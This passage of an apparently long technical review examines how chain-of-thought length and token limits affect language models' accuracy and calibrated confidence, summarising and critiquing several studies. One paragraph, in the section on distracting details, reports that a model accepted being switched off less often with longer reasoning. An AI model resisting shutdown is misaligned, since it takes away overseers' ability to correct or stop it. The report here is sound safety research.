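The ordinary models showed no such improvement. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning and worse at the end, with no consistent pattern in between. In the few cases where a straight line fitted the scores well, the trend was usually towards worse calibration. An ordinary model's chain of thought tends to support one answer directly, and more such text might increase the model's confidence in that answer.

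Yoon and colleagues report that most of the trends for reasoning models are statistically significant. The usual test assumes independent observations, but all eleven points come from the same questions and each longer version of a chain contains the shorter ones, so the significance is overstated. The large difference between no chain and a full chain is more convincing than the fitted slopes.

Using "Wait" to force the models to continue past the end of their chains did not reliably improve calibration further, and on some questions longer reasoning makes overconfidence worse. How much the later parts of a chain help probably depends on what the model writes there.

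### Stopping a model and changing a model

None of the 36 comparisons tested what happens when software interrupts the reasoning, so their result isn't evidence about time limits. Thirty are between models with different training, and the other six are between Qwen3's two modes. A time limit leaves the training unchanged and removes part of the text. Comparing the figures for one pair of models shows how much this difference matters.

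| Model and reasoning | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, its usual chain | 71.8% | 0.129 | 51.7% | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, full chain | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, no chain | 69.7% | 0.150 | 45.7% | 0.359 |

R1-Distill-Qwen was much better calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct when it used its full chain of thought, but with no chain it was worse calibrated on both datasets and less accurate. An operator who picks a reasoning model because its stated confidence is well calibrated, and then cuts off its reasoning to save money, may lose that advantage. Cutting less of the reasoning would presumably lose only part of it.

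Training in long reasoning isn't strictly necessary for the benefit either. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning into the prompts of three ordinary models, which then reasoned in a similar style. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 59.6% to 62.2%. Qwen2.5-Instruct's ECE improved much less, from 0.309 to 0.269. The written reasoning therefore seems to account for a good part of the difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones, though how much varies greatly.

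### Removing the alternatives

To find out which parts of the text matter, if any, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's chains, then had R1-Distill-Qwen answer from the edited text. One edit removed expressions of doubt such as "maybe" and "I think". Another removed the alternatives the model had considered and its backtracking, leaving only the steps that supported its final answer. Both edits started from a chain without the added confidence assessment, so the second row of this table is the fair baseline for them.

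| Text before the answer | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No confidence assessment | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No expressions of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
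| No chain | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised accuracy slightly, but it also raised the ECE to about the level of a model that hadn't reasoned at all. Removing the explicit assessment of confidence made much less difference. R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence seems to depend mostly on whether another candidate came up during the search for an answer and whether the model could rule that candidate out.

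Without expressions of doubt, R1-Distill-Qwen became overconfident, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. On TriviaQA it reported either 95% or 65% almost every time, and its answers were generally right at 95% and generally wrong at 65%. A threshold between the two would sort the answers well, even though neither number matches how often the answers were right.

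The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the alternatives alone. In the published example of the edits, the version without alternatives also lacks expressions of doubt, so some of the rise in ECE must come from losing those. Every edited chain also argues only for its own answer, and a person who read only those arguments would become more confident in it too. To isolate the effect of the alternatives, an experiment would also need to delete an equal amount of other text.

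This helps explain why stopping a chain of thought early can harm the reliability of stated confidence more than the accuracy of answers. On a factual question, the model often reaches its answer early and uses the remaining text to consider other candidates. If software cuts the chain after the first candidate, the answer may well be right, but the model won't have written down any reasons to doubt it.

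### Chain length as a sign of uncertainty

A reasoning model usually ends its chain once it has settled on an answer, so it tends to write more on questions that are hard for it. The length of a finished chain therefore gives some indication of whether the answer is right, and software can measure it by counting tokens. This is consistent with *The Coupling Tax*, where chains that finished on their own had high accuracy. Length is only a rough guide and works best for comparing questions of the same type, since a long calculation takes many tokens even if every step is easy.

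A token limit hides how long some chains of thought would have run. If a chain would naturally run to T tokens and the limit is L, the software records only the smaller number. All chains longer than L therefore have the same recorded length, whether the model was about to finish or needed ten times as many tokens.

Suppose a model answers eight questions, four correctly and four wrongly, and software treats a shorter chain of thought as a sign of higher confidence. The table shows the AUROC of that signal under several limits, assuming the same four answers stay right so that only the signal changes.

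| Limit | Lengths for right answers | Lengths for wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400, 700, 1,500, 3,000 | 2,500, 5,000, 6,000, 9,000 | 0.94 |
| At most 2,000 tokens | 400, 700, 1,500, 2,000 | 2,000 each | 0.88 |
| At most 500 tokens | 400, 500, 500, 500 | 500 each | 0.63 |
| Exactly 2,000 tokens | 2,000 each | 2,000 each | 0.50 |

A generous cap on the length of a chain of thought does little harm, because reaching it is a warning. Nearly every chain reaches a tight cap, so the warning no longer distinguishes one question from another. Forcing every chain to the same length, as Jurayj and colleagues did, removes the warning completely unless the software records where the model first tried to stop.

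A model may not be able to tell from its own chain of thought that it was interrupted. A forced stop adds the usual closing marker, so the model has to infer from the content that something is missing. This is fairly obvious when a calculation breaks off halfway, but not when a paragraph about Cleisthenes ends just before the model would have thought of Pericles.

A token cap also removes the most text from chains on the hardest questions. Yoon and colleagues cut every chain by the same percentage, so at the halfway point a 400-token chain lost 200 tokens and a 3,000-token chain lost 1,500. A 1,000-token cap would leave the short chain intact and remove two thirds of the long one. If the model has the most to doubt in long chains, a cap should distort its stated confidence most on the questions where a warning would be useful. The percentage cuts can't show whether this happens.

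### Stopping when the model is ready

The alternative to a fixed limit is to stop each chain at a different point, depending on how the reasoning is going. The simplest rule uses the model's stated confidence:

1. Every 500 tokens, software copies the chain so far, closes the copy, and asks for an answer and a confidence figure.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, say 90%, the system returns that answer and stops.
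3. If it doesn't, the software discards the copy and the model continues the original chain.

The checks are cheap. If each one takes 20 tokens, eight of them add 160 tokens to a 4,000-token chain, or 4%.

Such a rule saves computation on easy questions without taking it from hard ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions with no token limit, 60 are easy and take 3,000 tokens each, and 40 are hard and take 6,000 each. The model gets 57 of the easy questions and 24 of the hard ones right. A stopping rule might end the easy chains at 1,000 tokens and lose two right answers. A fixed cap of 3,000 tokens per question would use the same total but cut every hard chain in half, which might lose twelve right answers.

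| Method | Tokens, excluding checks | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 420,000 | 81 |
| Cap of 3,000 tokens | 300,000 | 69 |
| Stopping rule | 300,000 | 79 |

Both methods use 29% fewer tokens. The stopping rule lowers accuracy by 2 points and the cap lowers it by 12. These numbers are invented and depend on the rule correctly identifying the easy questions.

In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed a method based on this reasoning for deciding when a model can stop. They argue that a direct limit hurts overall performance because problems differ in difficulty. Their method treats the growing chain as a tree, in which a new idea adds a branch, and tries to detect when the model has stopped producing new reasoning. The model gets more tokens while it is still trying different approaches and can stop once it keeps returning to the same branches.

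Wu and colleagues use probes to detect that point. A probe is a small program trained to predict something, such as whether the current answer is right, from the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. It needs no extra tokens, because those numbers already exist. But the operator needs access to the network's internals, and a probe made for one model generally has to be retrained for another.

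Software can also use the spread of the model's output probabilities, measured as entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible answer. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.22 bits, and a stopping rule might end the reasoning. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is about 1.56 bits, and the model would continue. Low entropy means the model strongly favours one answer, which may be wrong.

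A stopping rule that saves many tokens and loses little accuracy can still make a model's stated confidence much less reliable. On TriviaQA, stopping R1-Distill-Qwen before it reasons eliminates the entire chain of thought and lowers accuracy by 3 points, which many operators would accept. But the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.042 to 0.150. If a person or program will act on the model's confidence, the rule also has to preserve calibration.

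Early stopping also relies on confidence when it is least informative. The AUROC of R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence on TriviaQA was 0.689 before any reasoning and 0.782 at the end. A 90% threshold that works for finished chains would therefore probably let through more wrong answers if software applied it after a few hundred tokens.

Checking repeatedly makes this worse, because confidence moves up and down along the chain and the rule stops the chain the first time confidence crosses the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% confidence, and a model heading for a wrong answer has a 10% chance of exceeding it at any one check. Over ten independent checks, the model would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of exceeding it at least once. Successive checks on one chain are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 10% unless confidence hardly moved.

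Requiring high confidence at two checks in a row would reduce these accidental stops but use some extra tokens. It is also better to choose the threshold by running the whole rule on a separate set of questions and counting the errors among the answers it returns. A threshold taken from finished chains ignores the effect of repeated checks. The resulting error rate applies only to similar questions. A threshold tuned on trivia might stop a model far too early on competition mathematics, where an answer that looks settled after 1,000 tokens is more likely to be wrong.

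## Questions on which longer reasoning increases overconfidence or error

In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, a reasoning model's stated confidence became more accurate as its chain of thought went on. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, concluded instead that larger reasoning budgets make a model overconfident. However, their models were judging how confident scientists were, rather than judging their own answers.

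### Judging the confidence of experts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, labels many statements in its reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence, depending on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from 300 statements and asked language models to restore them. They set a similar task with 1,053 chemicals and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has grouped by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

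They varied the reasoning budget for one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

| Reasoning budget | Correct labels on climate statements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 tokens (the best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens (the worst result) | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens | 41.7% |

Compared with no reasoning, the rise to 45.0% is ten more correct labels out of 300, and the drop to 35.7% is 18 fewer. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and comparing only the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates the difference between them. Accuracy with the largest budget was the same as with no reasoning. On the cancer data, accuracy dropped from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model was allowed to reason, and was 62.2% with the largest budget. This drop is more convincing because the cancer data had more items.

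To measure overconfidence, Lacombe and colleagues scored the four climate labels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average score with the experts' average. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens of reasoning. On the cancer data, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. (These percentages are apparently relative to the experts' average.) Both increases happened within the first 400 tokens, so they are better evidence about starting to reason than about reasoning at great length.

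None of these figures measures the model's confidence in its own answers. If the model labels a statement "high" confidence when the IPCC gave it medium, it has overestimated the evidence, but it could be 95% sure of its label or only 40% sure. The experiment didn't measure this, so the expected calibration error (ECE) and the overconfidence gap can't be calculated.

Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the average score. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, scored just 0.010 above the experts on average but got only 33.9% of the labels right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reasoning models did not always overrate the evidence more than other models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, was 0.066 too high, while the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, which doesn't, was 0.230 too high.

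The result might still apply to a model's confidence in its own answers. Most IPCC statements sound plausible, so a chain of thought about one will probably contain more reasons to believe it than to doubt it. Lacombe and colleagues suggest that longer chains may introduce false justifications or circular arguments. If so, such arguments could also make a model too sure of an answer it has just given, but their experiment can't show whether they do.

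Search improved the results far more than reasoning did. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% of the climate labels right by reasoning alone and 89.3% when it could search the web. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than the amount of reasoning. But the IPCC reports are online, and each label appears in brackets after its statement. A search for the statement could return the original sentence with its label, and Lacombe and colleagues describe no step to prevent this. The gain of about 41 points may therefore show mainly that the model could look up the answer.

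### Trap questions and early commitment

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, asked a model how confident it was in its answers to 47 questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall every day and slides back 2 metres every night. The frog reaches the top on day eight, because it starts that day at 7 metres, but its net gain of 1 metre a day suggests ten days.

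They suspect that long reasoning makes mistakes like this worse through early commitment, which they call hypothesis lock-in. It works in three steps.

1. The model forms a first hypothesis, such as "the frog gains 1 metre a day".
2. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model is more likely to write things that support the hypothesis than things that contradict it.
3. When the model reports its confidence, its chain of thought contains many steps that agree with one another, and it takes this agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

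In the strict version of this account, the model never abandons its first hypothesis. If that hypothesis is wrong with probability ε, accuracy stays at 1 − ε however long the model reasons. With a mean confidence of c(B) after B tokens, the overconfidence gap is

gap(B) = c(B) − (1 − ε)

so the gap grows whenever confidence grows. For example, if 40% of first hypotheses are wrong and confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the gap rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Hiremath and Hiremath expect an earlier phase in which a little reasoning corrects simple mistakes. ECE should then fall at first and rise later, which gives a U-shaped curve.

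The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with four prompts. The first asked for a direct answer, the second for two or three sentences before the answer, the third for step-by-step work, and the fourth for several approaches, with checks. The paper treats these as budgets of about 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, although the limits were not enforced. A follow-up prompt asked for a confidence figure between 0 and 1, and each question was run three times. For a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the paper reports results only for direct answers.

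Only 574 of 1,368 calls (42%) produced a valid response to a trap question, meaning one with an answer and a confidence figure that software could read. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that an uncertain model may be more likely to hedge or refuse, in which case the valid responses would be the more confident ones. The 42% is also hard to interpret because 1,368 is 57 questions × 3 runs × 4 prompts × 2 models, so the total seems to include ten questions that weren't traps, as well as calls to the larger model at budgets for which there are no results.

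Adding the reported gap to the accuracy gives Llama-3.1-8B's mean confidence, shown in the last column.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Overconfidence gap | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.044 | 0.493 | 0.954 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.104 | 0.249 | 0.981 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.050 | 0.336 | 0.989 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.015 | 0.245 | 0.984 |

The reported expected calibration error (ECE) rises and then falls, the reverse of a U. It drops from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015 as reasoning goes from light to heavy, which is where it should grow if the theory is right. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the curve has the wrong shape, but they call it partial support because calibration did not improve at every step.

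The reported expected calibration errors (ECE) and gaps cannot both be right, because ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy on the same answers. With heavy reasoning, the absolute gap is 0.245, so the ECE should be at least that, about 17 times the reported value. The figures in all four rows are inconsistent in this way, as are those for the larger model, which has an ECE of 0.035 and a gap of 0.155.

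Averaging over the three runs doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the rule holds within each run and therefore for the average too. Nor does a simple scaling error, since the reported ECE is 9% of the gap with no reasoning and 42% of it with light reasoning. Either the two columns come from different sets of answers or at least one of them is wrong. (Hiremath and Hiremath also write that the gap was above 0.25 at every budget, but two of the values in their table are just below it.)

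If the gaps and accuracies are correct, more reasoning made the model less overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy halved, from 0.493 with no reasoning to 0.245 with heavy reasoning. Accuracy rose by 28 points, while confidence hardly changed because it was already about 0.95 and had little room to rise. This contradicts the strict version of early commitment, in which accuracy stays the same. The gap did grow between light and medium reasoning, when accuracy fell by 8 points, but each of the five conditions had only about 115 of the 574 responses, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

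Hiremath and Hiremath also cite repeated mistakes as evidence of early commitment. The model accepted the same invalid syllogism with full confidence both when it answered directly and when it wrote a few sentences first. But a model that answers directly has no chain of thought in which to become committed, and ten of the eleven confidently wrong answers they list came from the direct condition. The two syllogism runs were also separate, so the repetition may only mean that this question reliably misleads the model.

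A better test would make the model answer at several points along a single chain of thought, as Yoon and colleagues did. If the model commits to an answer early, its wrong answers should stay the same while its confidence in them rises. An experimenter could also insert a wrong first step into the chain and measure how often the model recovers.

Hiremath and Hiremath propose, but haven't tested, a stopping rule called CABStop, which ends the reasoning when stated confidence exceeds a separate estimate of accuracy by more than, say, 0.10. The estimate could come from how often several continuations of the chain reach the same answer. With a perfect estimate, the rule would stop Llama-3.1-8B at the first check, because the model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was never below 0.245. The rule would therefore detect this model's overconfidence without reducing it.

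### Estimates with a margin of uncertainty

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with the providers' effort settings. Bayesian elicitation means asking an expert to estimate an unknown quantity and say how uncertain the estimate is. The 400 questions covered personality, health and jobs. One was what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models gave a best estimate and a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

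The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort setting. Taking 95% as the stated confidence, that is an overconfidence gap of 0.51 to 0.86. Across nine reasoning models, raising effort from low to medium to high did not significantly change how often the intervals contained the true value (p = 0.25). The intervals got wider relative to the estimates at higher effort, so if anything the models became slightly more cautious. To match that 95% confidence, the intervals would typically have needed to be two to five times as wide.

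Higher effort still reduced error for some models. The median error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23% at every effort level.

Missing answers can make extra reasoning look harmful. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a median error of 5.9% at low effort and 24.2% at high effort. But low effort limited it to 2,000 tokens, and 88.8% of its responses at that setting were invalid because it reached the limit before giving an answer. The 5.9% is therefore based on about 45 questions, probably easy ones, while the 24.2% is based on all 400.

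Hobor and colleagues also gave some models web search, which made their estimates worse. Models came closer to the truth with search than without it in only 39.8% of comparisons, and the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than doubled. The questions asked for figures that the researchers had calculated from raw data and that did not appear in published sources, so a search could find related numbers but usually not the answer. The IPCC's labels, however, are published, which may explain why search helped so much in that study and did harm in this one.

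Hobor and colleagues think effort made little difference because a model that doesn't know the relevant facts can't get them by reasoning. One could easily test this by putting the relevant data in the prompt and varying the effort again.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. The HiToM benchmark tests this ability with stories in which people move an object and leave the room one after another. The questions range in difficulty from where the object is to where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is.

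In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 got 83.8% of these questions right at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored 48.1% in reasoning mode, 55.8% with reasoning switched off, and 70.6% when budget forcing limited it to 1,500 tokens. The effort setting made almost no difference on two benchmarks with simpler questions about beliefs.

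Gong and colleagues argue that a guess about someone's beliefs, unlike a mathematical argument, has no intermediate steps that a model can check, so further reasoning adds noise and can replace a correct first impression. They also blame the multiple-choice format. When they removed the answer options from HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning got worse. In the reasoning chains they examined, reasoning models often searched for ways to justify one of the options instead of following the story.

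The limit on output length may be a simpler explanation. Gong and colleagues limited the whole output to 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, or about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens at a typical four characters per token. Many of these outputs may have run out of tokens before reaching an answer, as happened in *The Coupling Tax*. Ending the chain of reasoning at 1,500 tokens would then help mainly by leaving room to answer. The same could apply to o3 if its hidden reasoning counted towards the limit.

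Gong and colleagues also stopped the chain of thought when the model was about to write "wait" for the third time. This raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on HiToM from 57.1% to 70.1% and changed its scores on the easier benchmarks by less than half a point. This pattern fits both explanations, because the easier questions need shorter chains. To tell them apart, one could count how many wrong outputs contain no final answer, or repeat the test with a much larger output limit.

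The study did not measure confidence, but o3 was more overconfident at high effort unless its confidence fell as much as its accuracy.

### Simple questions with distracting details

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In the simplest tasks, they told a model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and then asked how many fruits it had. The correct answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distractions were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it improved with longer reasoning when the distractions were code.

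Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. They either requested a larger or smaller budget, or let the model answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length. The second method often showed the larger effect. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but this did not happen when they varied the requested budget.

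The ranked answers are weaker evidence about what a limit would do, although differences in difficulty can't explain the result because the answers compared are to the same question. A chain of thought may become long because it has gone wrong, for example when the model reaches a contradiction and starts again, and cutting it short would not necessarily give a correct answer. Operators can change a requested budget, so results from the first method are more useful in practice.

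Another task was to predict students' grades from data about their lives. As its reasoning budget grew, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, which had a 0.73 correlation with actual grades, and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but much less predictive. Showing it 8 or 16 example students with their grades largely corrected this. Longer reasoning seems to have hurt its predictions mainly when it had no such examples to check its ideas against.

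Gema and colleagues designed most of their tasks to expose this problem, so their results show that it exists but not how common it is. They found no such drop in accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking method on four other benchmarks. Longer answers were less accurate on two and more accurate on the other two. When misleading material was added to the prompts, they were less accurate on all four.

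In the chains of thought that Gema and colleagues read, models seemed to keep reconsidering rather than commit early to an answer. On the counting questions, they considered the simple answer, "two fruits", which was right, and then went back to the irrelevant details. In the longest chains on logic puzzles, they tried one arrangement after another and kept questioning deductions they had already made. Long reasoning can therefore fail in at least two opposite ways, through early commitment or through too much reconsideration. Encouraging a model to reconsider its first answer might prevent some failures of the first kind but cause more of the second.

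Reasoning length can also change answers that aren't simply right or wrong. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with the most. For o3, the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions Gema and colleagues tried showed flat or noisy trends, so this is not a general effect of long reasoning.

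### Why the results differ

These studies conflict less with the findings of Yoon and colleagues than their titles suggest. Only two of them measured a model's confidence in its own answers while varying how much it reasoned, and neither shows overconfidence growing overall. Overconfidence fell in the data from Hiremath and Hiremath, and reasoning effort made no clear difference in the study by Hobor and colleagues. It remains unexplained why longer reasoning clearly improved calibration on trivia but not on population statistics.

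The difficulty of the questions could partly explain the overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models and found that they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard–easy effect. It arises when accuracy changes more with difficulty than confidence does. In one test, LifeEval, a model guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gave the probability that its guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%.

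If confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, calibration should improve when reasoning raises accuracy and worsen when reasoning lowers it. This fits the results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose confidence stayed at 95% or more while its accuracy changed greatly. It doesn't explain the results of Yoon and colleagues, who chose questions on which accuracy barely changed and still found a large improvement in calibration. On those questions, reasoning must have changed confidence.

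Training may matter as well. Yoon and colleagues found the improvement in models trained for long reasoning but not in ordinary ones, and Llama-3.1-8B is an ordinary model. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.037 for five reasoning models and 0.150 for six ordinary models with similar accuracy, but they did not vary the budget of any one model. Training can't account for Hobor and colleagues' results, since nine of their eleven models were reasoning models.

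The studies also started from different amounts of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues saw the largest difference between no chain of thought and a full one. The reasoning models that Hobor and colleagues tested could all do some reasoning even at low effort, so they might already have had most of the benefit. The two ordinary models in that study were about as overconfident, which is evidence against this explanation, but weak evidence because they were different models from the reasoning ones. Testing the same reasoning models with reasoning switched off would be a much better check.

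How models are asked about their confidence may matter just as much. LifeEval gives models a range and asks for a probability, while Hobor and colleagues set the probability at 95% and asked for a range. Reasoning models were well calibrated on average on LifeEval, but newer models from the same four companies did very badly when asked for a range. Perhaps models can judge a given range better than they can choose one, or life expectancy may be a more familiar subject than the results of personality surveys. Telling these explanations apart would require asking for both kinds of answer about the same quantities.

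The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Yoon and colleagues' edited reasoning chains suggest that, on trivia, reasoning improves calibration by bringing up other possible answers. On a trap question, the model's reasoning may never include the right answer, and on a counting question with distractions, the alternatives it considers are irrelevant. This would explain why the same number of extra tokens can help on one task and do harm on another. To test this, researchers would have to record which alternatives come up on each kind of question, then add or remove them while keeping the chain the same length.

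## Limits on the information a decision weighs

A limit on computation can change how much each piece of evidence counts in a decision. A person in a hurry may rely on habit or look only at the strongest evidence. A language model may skip checks that would cast doubt on its first answer, sometimes even when nobody has set a limit.

### Habit and evidence

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, proposed a mathematical model of an agent that can't afford to evaluate every option fully. The agent starts with a prior, the probability that it would choose each action before working anything out. Computation moves it from the prior towards better actions:

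p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Σ p₀(x′) e^(βU(x′))

Here p₀(x) is the prior probability of action x, U(x) is its utility (how good its outcome is), and β reflects how much computation the agent can use. The sum covers all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the habitual action is wrong, with a prior of 0.8 and a utility of 0, and the right action has a prior of 0.2 and a utility of 1.

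| β | Chance of choosing the wrong action | Distance from the prior, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 1.34 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.32 |

At β = 1, the right action has a weight of 0.2 × e, or about 0.54, and the wrong one has a weight of 0.8. The agent still chooses wrongly with probability 0.8 / 1.34, or about 0.60.

Taking logarithms separates habit from evidence:

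ln(chance of right / chance of wrong) = ln(0.2 / 0.8) + β × (1 − 0)

The habit contributes −1.39 at any value of β, while the difference in utility counts in proportion to β. Less computation therefore reduces the weight of the utility difference but doesn't change the weight of the habit. In this example, the right action becomes the more likely choice only when β exceeds 1.39.

A limit does much less harm when the prior favours the right action. If that action had a prior of 0.8, the chance of error would be 0.20 at β = 0, 0.08 at β = 1 and 0.01 at β = 3.

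The formula comes from a trade-off. The agent chooses the probabilities that maximise

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / p₀(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its prior, and 1/β sets the penalty for moving. Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from assumptions about the resources needed to move, including that less probable outcomes take more resources to reach and that the resources used in successive steps add up. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021), a model from economics, uses the same measure for the cost of acquiring information.

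One can also think of β as the length of a search. The agent draws actions at random from its prior until its resources run out, then takes the best one. In the example, it errs only if every draw produces the wrong action, so the chance of error after m draws is 0.8ᵐ. That is 0.64 after two draws and 0.17 after eight, and the latter is about the same as the chance of error at β = 3.

In this account, the agent doesn't know about its limit. Ortega and Braun argue that an agent that tried to work out the best use of limited computation would face a harder problem than the original. Their searcher resembles a language model that software cuts off without warning. A model that is told its token budget can change its approach, but the formula doesn't describe that change. The formula also gives no way to convert tokens or seconds into β, and Ortega and Braun leave the connection with a program's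 running time to later work.

The prior also affects how well errors can be corrected. An agent with no habits, whose prior is the same for every action, chooses more randomly as its computation shrinks. An agent with a bad habit keeps making the same mistake, and a majority vote won't remove it. At β = 1 in the example, the majority of three independent runs would be wrong 64% of the time, compared with 60% for a single run.

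### Using fewer cues

People under time pressure often ignore part of the evidence. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988) had people choose between gambles on a computer that hid each payoff and probability until they opened it with a mouse. Under time pressure, people read faster and concentrated on a subset of the information. When the pressure was severe, they also switched to comparing the gambles one attribute at a time instead of evaluating each gamble in full.

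Take-the-best, a rule that Gigerenzer and Goldstein studied in 1996, bases each decision on a single cue. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, a person checks cues in order of validity and stops at the first one that distinguishes the cities. A cue's validity is the share of correct judgements it gives among the pairs it distinguishes.

Take-the-best and a weighted sum give different answers for the invented pair of cities below. In the weighted sum, each cue's weight is ln(v / (1 − v)), where v is the cue's validity.

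| Cue | Validity | Weight | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International airport | 0.85 | 1.73 | Yes | No |
| University | 0.75 | 1.10 | No | Yes |
| Major stadium | 0.70 | 0.85 | No | Yes |

Take-the-best picks city A because of its airport, without using the other cues. The weighted sum favors B, 1.95 to 1.73. If the cues' errors are independent, all the evidence together gives A a 45% chance of being larger.

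A person who always stops at the airport cue and reports 85% confidence would still be well calibrated over many pairs, because that cue is right 85% of the time. But they would report the same 85% for this pair and for a pair in which all three cues favour A, where the chance that A is correct is about 98%. Ignoring evidence can therefore make confidence much less useful for spotting errors, even when average confidence is correct.

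Ignoring evidence doesn't always reduce accuracy. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulation of judging which of two German cities has more people, take-the-best, which uses only the best cue that distinguishes the two cities, did at least as well as multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the cues. If the weights of the weaker cues are unreliable, using them can add more error than information.

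Take-the-best keeps the strongest cue at full weight and drops the rest, whereas in Ortega and Braun's formula a limit weakens all the evidence about utility equally. An experiment could distinguish the two using choices where habit favours one option and the strongest cue favours the other. A shorter deadline should push people towards habit if the formula is right, and towards the cue if they are using take-the-best.

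### Reasoning about questions that cannot be settled

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, applied the idea behind take-the-best to language models, treating each step in a chain of thought as another cue. Some of the paper's questions, such as which two powers would sign the first binding treaty on AI safety, had no answer that anyone could know. Bogdan predicted that more reasoning would make models less likely to recognise this.

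The main experiment used 31 such questions and 14 control questions with definite answers, six on arithmetic and eight on probability. Seven models answered every question five times under each of five prompts, which gave 7,875 responses. The prompts asked for a direct answer, at most 3 steps, about 7 steps, about 15 steps, or step-by-step reasoning of any length. Each unsettled question included the option "cannot be determined", which was the only answer counted as correct.

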